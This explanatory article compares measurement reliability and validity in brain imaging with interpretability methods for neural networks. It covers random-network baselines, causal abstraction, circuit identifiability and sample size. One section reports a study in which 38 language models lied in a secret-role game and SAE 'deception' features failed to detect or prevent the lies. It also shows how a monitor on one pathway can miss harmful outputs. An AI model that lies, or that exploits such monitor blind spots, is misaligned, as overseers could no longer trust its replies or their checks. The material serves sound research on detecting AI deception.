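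In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, an AI model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the AI model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

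In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from trained and random networks similarly well in many settings. The random networks did relatively worse when the models were small.

In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The explanations then scored near chance. This control resembles the dead salmon more closely than the random network does, because almost nothing about the text reaches the SAE. A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, and its layers transform that vector without erasing it.

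That is enough to produce features with simple explanations. In the random networks, one feature fired on the word "small", another on "tasks" and another on "Christian". Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each feature fired by its entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in the feature's strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth in the same way. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

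The SAEs therefore found something in trained networks that random ones lacked, but the average explanation score did not reflect it. The score was also insensitive to SAE quality. Some SAEs with very small dictionaries reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations noticeably worse than the standard ones, but their explanations scored about the same. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to capture what a network has learned. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current title describes the result better.

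### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods that intervene on a network can fail too, although they may seem safer because a random network does not perform the task. The paper examines causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and tests whether changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables.

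For name completion, a possible algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the answer. In the earlier example about Anna and Tom, Anna gives the drink, so the order is ABAB and the answer is "Tom". If Tom gives it, the order is ABBA and the answer is "Anna". The test has four steps:

1. Train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that one part of them holds the order of the names.
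2. Replace that part, in a run on an ABAB prompt, with the same part from an ABBA prompt.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, in this case "Anna".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. One is that different inputs always lead to different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then run the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activations, calculating the variable, and writing back whatever activations produce the required answer.

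In practice, Pythia models with random weights also reached 100% accuracy on held-out name-completion prompts with a powerful non-linear map. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once training had finished.

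The proof does not guarantee that a researcher could learn the perfect map from limited data. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, one of the three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. Causal abstraction with linear maps can still be meaningful despite the proof, but a linear map can only find information that the network stores linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Researchers can allow more complex maps to find that information, but there is no agreed limit on how complex the maps should be. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes. For alignment maps, a researcher could at least report how well the same kind of map does on a random network.

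### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher picks a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the real network and for B null networks. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real network as one of the candidates. If it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to hold any rank. The test is therefore valid for any number of null networks B, but a small B limits how low the p-value can go. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. With 100, the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four null networks match or beat the real one.

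The paper first demonstrates the problem on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. These correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them, as it did for the salmon. But a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not remove this result, because the random network does carry some information about the words.

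Three further experiments compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 null networks:

| Property | Trained network | Null networks | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with null networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights random | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All weights random | Every layer better | Only middle layers significantly better |
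| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Random layers, trained embeddings | Much better | Final layers better, by a small margin |

The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The test used 1,000 sentences, and the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, so a test with more sentences might have detected what BERT had learned.

In the third experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was already about 0.45 for the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after they passed through all the random layers. The final layers of the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations higher than those of the random networks. The random networks' scores varied so little from one another that even a small improvement was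 many standard deviations. A researcher should report the size of the improvement along with the p-value.

A researcher who tests many layers or features still has to correct for the number of tests. With a Bonferroni correction for the 12 layers of BERT, the threshold is 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, and reaching it takes at least 239 null networks. For 16,384 SAE features, it would take more than 327,000. The researcher can use far fewer by keeping only the best score from each null network and comparing every real score with those, a method fMRI researchers use across voxels. Twenty are then enough in principle, although each one needs its own SAE.

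### What a random network still carries

One objection to these tests is that a random network receives the input and passes much of it on, whereas a dead salmon has no information about the photographs. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE trained on a random network may correctly describe this simple processing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is available from the words themselves.

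The objection is correct, so beating chance and beating a random network support different claims. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy on a sentiment task, and a probe scores 70% on random networks and 74% on the trained one. A company that only wants to detect sentiment can count all 24 points above chance, but a researcher who claims that the network learned to represent sentiment through training can count only the 4 points above the random networks.

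A trained network can even score lower than a random one. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map worked perfectly on random versions of the two smallest Pythia models but less well after training. They suggest that training had made the necessary information harder to reach. Even when a trained network scores higher than a random one, showing that it uses the information requires an intervention such as patching.

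### Choosing a null model

Because random weights leave so much in place, the choice of null model determines what a researcher can conclude:

| Null model | What it removes | What a better score on the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry information about the label |
| Fresh noise for every token | Almost all information about the text | The finding depends on the text |
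| All weights random | Everything learned in training | Training contributed to the finding |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | What that block learned | The finding depends on that block |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned later | Later training contributed |
| Randomly rotated activations | The special role of individual neurons | The finding is specific to those neurons |

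Some null models are uninformative for some methods. Rotation preserves every distance and angle between activation vectors, so an ordinary linear probe does equally well before and after it. Rotation therefore cannot serve as a null model for that probe, but it is useful for testing a claim that single neurons have meanings. For circuits, researchers can also compare the circuit with random sets of connections of the same size, as Mahale did.

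Trained embeddings need particular care. In the experiment on place names, the null networks kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured only the geography that the layers added. The network had also learned the embeddings in training, so the result doesn't show how much geography it learned in total.

The comparison also depends on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues used Pythia's starting weights as one null model, and for others drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the redrawn networks resembled the trained network more closely than the starting network did, possibly because the overall size of the weights changes during training. A researcher who used only the starting weights could therefore mistake a difference in scale for something the network had learned.

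Many of these null models take little compute to build. Shuffling labels or rotating saved activations doesn't require running the network again, and randomising one block takes a single new run over the prompts. Repeating the analysis usually takes the most compute, especially if it involves training an SAE.

### Descriptions in plain language

Some newer methods use a second language model, known as a verbaliser, to describe activations in ordinary sentences. But the verbaliser has knowledge of its own and could produce a plausible answer without learning anything about the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using a baseline in which the verbaliser received the original text instead of the activations.

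They studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model continue. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions, which earlier studies had also used, asked for facts such as a country's currency. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
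| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so success on these questions is not evidence that a verbaliser has extracted anything from the activations beyond what is in the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations of one layer. An ordinary Llama model given only this reconstruction also averaged 0.64.

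They then trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, which gave it knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. When a person's details fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the details between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and details were pure fantasy, both methods scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the answers.

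The most revealing test reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had been trained on the fantasy biographies and the model under study had not. A faithful description of the activations could not have contained the answers. But across the six questions, LIT averaged 27% accuracy and Patchscopes 37%, slightly more than the 24% and 35% they scored when both models had been trained on the biographies. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that the verbaliser was using the other model's information about the biographies.

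The experiments used fairly small models and mostly factual questions, and Li and colleagues still consider verbalisers promising. They suggest that future tests collect inputs to which the two models give different answers. If the verbaliser switches to the other model's answer when it receives that model's activations, that would be evidence that it is reading them.

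## Repeatable results that are still wrong

A finding can replicate on new data and beat a random-network baseline, and the researcher can still be wrong about what it means. Reliability is how consistent a measure is, and validity is whether it measures what the researcher says it does. An adult's shoe size is very reliable, but it is not a valid measure of anxiety. A low ICC doesn't prove that a measure is invalid either, since a good measure of pain should change when the pain does.

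### Head movement as a stable trait

fMRI researchers usually treat head movement as noise, but people differ consistently in how much they move. In a study of people aged 4 to 22, *Age‐related change in task‐evoked amygdala—prefrontal circuitry* reports an ICC of 0.52 for head movement and below 0.40 for every measure of the amygdala's activity and connections. *Longitudinal test-retest neuroimaging data from healthy young adults in southwest China* found correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 between people's head movement in scans spread over three and a half years. The tendency is even partly inherited. A twin study, *Genetic and environmental influences on MRI scan quantity and quality*, attributes 29% to 65% of the variation in children's head movement to genes.

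Movement also consistently makes functional connectivity look weaker between distant regions and stronger between nearby ones. According to *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025), some researchers concluded that autism weakens long-distance connections when the autistic volunteers had simply moved more. Scanning the same volunteers again would probably have produced the same wrong result, because the autistic volunteers would have moved more the second time too.

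Kay and colleagues developed a test for this problem. They split each child's scan into a half with more movement and a half with less. A trait such as weight does not change during a scan, so if its association with connectivity differs between the halves, movement is the likely reason. They applied the test to 45 traits in 7,270 children from the ABCD Study, after standard software had cleaned the data. Movement significantly inflated the associations for 19 traits and weakened them for 17, with some traits in both groups. Discarding every time point with more than 0.2 mm of movement left only one trait with inflated associations, but did not reduce the number with weakened ones.

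Removing a stable distortion can make a measure less reliable and more valid at the same time. Suppose the variance of a connectivity score consists of 0.2 from lasting differences in the brain, 0.4 from lasting differences in movement and 0.4 from random noise:

| | With movement | Movement removed |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 |
| Correlation with the lasting brain difference | √(0.2 / 1.0) = 0.45 | √(0.2 / 0.6) = 0.58 |

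A researcher who picked the analysis with the higher ICC would pick the worse measure. *Reproducibility of resting-state functional connectivity in healthy aging and brain injury* found lower ICCs after discarding the time points with the most movement, and counts this as a disadvantage. But discarding data also shortens the scan, which itself lowers reliability, so the ICC alone cannot show whether it fell for that reason or because repeatable movement artifacts were removed.

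A frozen network doesn't move, but incidental properties of its prompts can cause the same problem. If the deceptive prompts in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe for deception may learn to detect length. It would then give consistent scores with every seed and every new sample from the same source. Kay and colleagues' approach suggests checking for this by comparing deceptive and honest prompts of the same length.

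### From brain activity to a mental process

Validity can also fail at the last step, when a researcher decides what a result means. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) described a common line of reasoning that he called reverse inference. A researcher finds that a region is active during a new task. Because earlier studies found the region active when people used a certain mental process, the researcher concludes that the new task involves that process.

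The conclusion does not follow, because other processes may activate the same region. In one of Poldrack's examples, the striatum, a region linked to reward, was more active in mother rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. The problem remains even when the original effect is dependable. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

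Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 published comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If a researcher initially thinks a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity in the area raises the probability to:

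0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

If the initial probability is 10%, it rises to only 20%. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence as the ratio of the two rates, 19.1% to 8.5%, or about 2.3. By convention, a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a value above 10 is strong.

These figures came from a cube 20 mm wide. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube at the same location and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube, so a smaller region was more specific to language. Poldrack also warned that the database sorted experiments into very broad categories, and that its selection of experiments may have biased the estimates.

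Poldrack held that reverse inference can suggest hypotheses and is stronger when behaviour supports the same conclusion. Some researchers took the argument to mean that reverse inference is never valid, a reading that *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls too pessimistic. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* recommends training classifiers on many studies at once, so that they have to distinguish a mental process from others that activate the same regions.

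### A feature labelled "deception"

The same calculation applies to a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on 80% of a model's deceptive replies and 5% of its honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 16, far better than that of Broca's area. But if only 1% of replies are deceptive, 10,000 replies divide up like this:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
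|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged replies, or 14%, are deceptive. In a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, 94% of flagged replies would be deceptive, so a good score on a balanced test can greatly overstate how well the feature will perform in use. Running the model again on the same text would flag the same 575 replies, so the result is perfectly repeatable even though 495 of the flags are false alarms. If the feature responds to deception as a topic, many of these false alarms might be honest summaries of fraud trials or spy novels.

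In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features with such labels during actual lies. They had 38 language models play a party game in which lying about a secret role helps the player, and every model lied at least once. For one of Google's Gemma models, SAE features that an AI model had labelled "deception and betrayal" or "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of the examples of lying. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

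These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, but they are consistent with how features are labeled, which is by the text that activates them most strongly. That text may be about betrayal, but this isn't evidence that the feature is involved when the model itself lies. Suppose the probability of deception is 1%, and a feature fires on only 10% of lies and 5% of honest replies. If the feature doesn't fire, the probability of deception only falls to 0.95%.

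An SAE can keep information about deception even if the labelled features miss it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes on all the SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and these probes detected deception about as well as probes on the raw activations, or slightly worse. DeLeeuw and colleagues likewise found that the features together separated replies that carried out insider trades from refusals. But the features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data", so they may have tracked whether the model placed a trade, not whether it was dishonest.

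### Information that the network does not use

Even a correct label can mislead if the network does nothing with the information. Suppose a network sees coloured shapes and has to name the shape. One hidden unit, h₁, stores the shape and another, h₂, stores the colour:

output = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe can read the colour from h₂ with perfect accuracy on any number of new images. But the network doesn't use h₂ to compute its output, so changing h₂ has no effect on the answer.

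*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases in both fields. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property affects the model's behaviour.

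Interventions can reveal what a system uses, but their results can also mislead. When researchers temporarily silence one brain area in zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately breaks down, but when they destroy the area permanently, the birds recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other areas that depend on its input, so the breakdown doesn't show that the area is essential for singing. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components may compensate for part of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. They recommend stating in advance what operation the component is proposed to perform, and which later quantities should change and which should not.

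### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Researchers rarely know the right answer when they study a brain or a language model, so they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was used in the Apple I, and a version of it ran Atari games. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was deterministic and gave them every transistor's state at every moment, so if a method failed, measurement noise or missing data couldn't be the reason.

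They first disabled one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, which a particular game may or may not need while it starts up. A neuroscientist might call some of them Donkey Kong transistors, though no transistor is dedicated to a particular game.

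The other methods also gave orderly results:

| Method | Result | How it compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | Some transistors appeared tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five shown as examples had no direct connection to brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region, as fMRI does | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
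| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | A map of influences between regions | Some were real, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Correct, but little help in explaining how the chip processes information |

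Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of starting a game. Interpretability researchers can write prompts that isolate one operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence against a carefully designed circuit study than against searching for patterns in arbitrary model behavior. It still shows that complete data and perfect repeatability are not enough to ensure a correct explanation. It also supports testing new methods on systems with a known design, as Miller and colleagues did with a network compiled from a program.

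### Two pathways to the same answer

Several explanations can also fit all the evidence a researcher has collected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

A candidate circuit keeps some of the network's nodes and sets the rest to 0. The table shows the output of the whole network and of each candidate, both in normal operation and when the researcher forces one node to 1. Forcing a node that a circuit leaves out has no effect on that circuit.

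| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In normal operation, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No other general preference can break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each node separately leaves only {A, B}. When X = 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 but {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Forcing B rules out {A} in the same way.

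In this example, a search program that breaks ties alphabetically would return {A} on every run. Its Jaccard index between runs would be 1, but it would always miss half the mechanism. A program that breaks ties at random would switch between {A} and {B}, which share nothing, so its average Jaccard index would be about 0.5. The researcher would at least learn of the second pathway from the changing results.

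Brains have similar backup systems. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a planned movement. Neurons in both halves of the brain held the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

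The two-node example was easy to solve because its designers knew where to intervene. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative. Adding a new kind of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will leave only one.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

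Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit small networks. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as these two:

(P or Q) and not (P and Q)

(P and not Q) or (Q and not P)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

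They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its steps. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Interventions could distinguish between the explanations in the two-node example, but here incompatible explanations passed even a stricter test than faithfulness.

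As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four operations.

The total of 45,543 probably overstates the disagreement. The search counted every circuit that worked, including any that only added unnecessary parts to a smaller one. For example, if {A} works alone, {A, B} could also pass a simple test of faithfulness and be counted separately, even though B is unnecessary. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

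All these networks were tiny, and exhaustive searches are impossible in a language model. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

### When instability is not an error

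If several explanations can fit a network equally well, two analyses can disagree without either being wrong. This may be true of two SAEs whose features differ but span nearly the same space, since each description can then be largely converted into the other. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays constant across training runs and revising the explanation to describe the network at that level. They cite studies in which a network kept much the same algorithm during training while the components that carried it out changed.

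The circuits {A} and {B} are not equivalent in this way, because they predict different results when a researcher forces A to 1. Researchers can test two competing explanations of a network by finding an intervention for which the explanations predict different results and carrying it out. If the explanations predict the same result for every intervention anyone can think of, the remaining disagreement is partly philosophical.

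Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation is right or wrong about it. If two explanations are incompatible, realists conclude that at least one is false or incomplete and that the evidence is not yet good enough. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network, so they can accept both. Méloux and colleagues compare accepting both to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

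In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions on activations may work by switching on normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network produces its answer. Researchers who had developed such a method replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. The warning matters most for understanding how the network normally works, while the reply matters most for steering it.

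Researchers who hold either position need to check for alternative explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side, but notes that a realist also needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, and that a useful-looking result can fool a pragmatist who has no null model to compare it with. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For the two-node network, before any intervention, that would mean reporting that either pathway is enough.

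Usefulness also depends on the task. Suppose Y = 1 means that a model gives a harmful answer. A company that knows only about {A} can predict every harmful answer by monitoring A, because A always equals X in normal operation. But setting A to 0 won't prevent any of those answers, because B will still produce them.

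## Larger samples, averaging and better-chosen measures

Averaging repeated measurements is the oldest remedy for noise. If the errors in different sessions are independent, averaging k sessions preserves the lasting differences between people and divides the error variance by k. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average, where ρ is the reliability of one session:

reliability of k sessions = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

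With task fMRI's average reliability of 0.397, averaging four sessions gives a reliability of 1.588 / 2.191, or 0.72. The table applies the formula to the earlier anxiety example, with a true correlation of 0.3 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8. The last two columns show what a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| Sessions per person | Reliability | Expected correlation | People | Total scans |
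|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 272 | 272 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 190 | 380 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 148 | 592 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 134 | 804 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 119 | 1,666 |

Averaging six sessions reaches the usual minimum reliability for clinical use, and averaging 14 reaches the standard for interpreting one person's score. But if a researcher only wants to detect the correlation, scanning more people once each takes the fewest scans. Averaging is impractical for very unreliable measures. The children's tasks in the ABCD Study had an average ICC of 0.054 between sessions, so reaching 0.80 would take about 70 sessions.

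The formula also counts every lasting difference between people as signal, including differences in head movement. In the earlier example, where brain differences contributed 0.2 of the variance, movement 0.4 and noise 0.4, averaging enough sessions would push the ICC towards 1, but the correlation between the averaged measure and the brain differences would never exceed √(0.2 / 0.6), or 0.58.

### Ten people scanned for hours

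For *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains* (2017), Gordon, Laumann and colleagues collected five hours of resting scans and six hours of task scans from each of ten adults. They named the dataset the Midnight Scan Club because every session began at midnight. To find out how much data a measure needs, they repeatedly compared a random portion of a person's resting data with a separate 70 minutes from the same person.

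| Measure | Data needed | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of connections between regions | 30 minutes | Correlation above 0.85 |
| Which network each region belongs to | 90 minutes | Overlap above 0.75 |
| How cleanly the brain divides into networks | 10 minutes | Difference below 3% |
| How efficiently the whole brain is connected | 90 minutes | Difference below 3% |
| How widely a region's connections spread across networks | Never highly reliable in most people | Correlation of 0.50 to 0.65 at best |

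The figures for connections and network membership exclude one volunteer who kept falling asleep. The correlations compare two maps of the same person's brain, so they partly reflect the pattern all brains share and are not ICCs. But each session's map was more similar to maps from the same person's other sessions than to other people's maps.

With less than 20 minutes of data, the efficiency score was noisy and also too high in everyone, so averaging across many people would not remove the bias. Averaging also hid real anatomy. Seven of the ten people had a patch of one network in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that was missing from the group's map. Similarly, a circuit averaged over a dataset can hide differences between templates.

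### Thousands of people scanned once

Dense scanning describes individuals well, but ten people are too few to show how brain differences correlate with abilities or symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured these correlations in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

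With 25 people, about the median for a neuroimaging study, the 99% confidence interval extended 0.52 on either side of the correlation, so two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions. Significant correlations replicated about 5% of the time in samples of under 500 and 25% of the time in samples of 1,964. A study would need 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the top 1% of correlations after correcting for multiple tests.

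More reliable scans would help only a little. Measurements of cortical thickness had a reliability above 0.96, yet their correlations with behaviour were also tiny. In these children, reliability was 0.48 for connectivity and 0.90 for the test of cognitive ability. Correcting for this unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.06 to 0.06 / √(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.09.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted these conclusions for single brain measures but not for models that combine many of them. Marek and colleagues had reported that the correlations for such models fell from an average of 0.46 in the training data to 0.17 in new people. Spisak and colleagues replied that 0.46 was not a valid estimate, because a model can fit its training data even when the outcomes are shuffled. When they used cross-validation,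 which tests each prediction on people left out of training, the inflation disappeared.

Spisak and colleagues used an algorithm they expected to perform better, and found that 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable predictions of five out of six characteristics. One of the five was age, which is easier to predict than most things psychologists study. The sixth was the flanker task, whose difference score has low reliability. They warn against generalising too far from six characteristics in one high-quality dataset.

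Part of the disagreement is about which effects are worth finding. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* found that 21 of 58 associations replicated with initial samples of 425 or fewer. Associations that needed more than 400 people explained less than 2% of the variation between people, too little to be of much practical use. A doctor choosing a treatment probably wouldn't care about an effect that small, though a scientist testing a theory might.

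Both sides agree that studies of changes within a person can use much smaller samples. Spisak and colleagues cite a model of pain, trained on only 20 people, that worked in more than 600 people from 20 other studies. It tracks a person's current pain, not who is generally more sensitive. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* found that its main within-person results held up in samples as small as 25, though some effects needed more people.

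Researchers can also choose participants who differ more. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, drew samples from a large British dataset to study how grey matter volume changes with age. Sampling mostly from the two ends of the age range, rather than the middle, increased the standardised effect by 60%. This cut the number of people needed for 80% replicability from about 200 to fewer than 100.

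With a limited budget, a researcher must trade the number of people against the length of each scan. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) derives a model in which one part of the error shrinks as the number of people, N, grows, and another shrinks as N × T grows, where T is the scan time per person. Longer scans reduce only the second part. In one dataset, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave a prediction accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40. Because recruiting each person also costs money, scans of about 30 minutes were the most cost-effective on average.

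### What takes the place of a person

The counterparts of people, sessions and scan time in a network study depend on what the researcher wants to make a claim about:

| Brain study | Claim about one network | Claim about networks in general |
|---|---|---|
| People | Prompts or templates | Separately trained networks |
| Sessions | New samples of prompts, or new SAE seeds | The same, repeated for each network |
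| Scan time | Number of prompts per sample | Number of prompts per network |

The earlier formula for templates and prompts also applies to claims about networks in general, with networks in place of templates. More prompts, like longer scans, reduce only one part of the error. Suppose the variance between networks is 1 and the variance between prompts is 100. Testing one network on 10,000 prompts gives an error variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and even a million prompts would leave it at about 1. Splitting the same 10,000 prompts evenly across ten networks gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. A researcher who tests only one network also can't tell how large the error is, because estimating the variance between networks requires comparing several.

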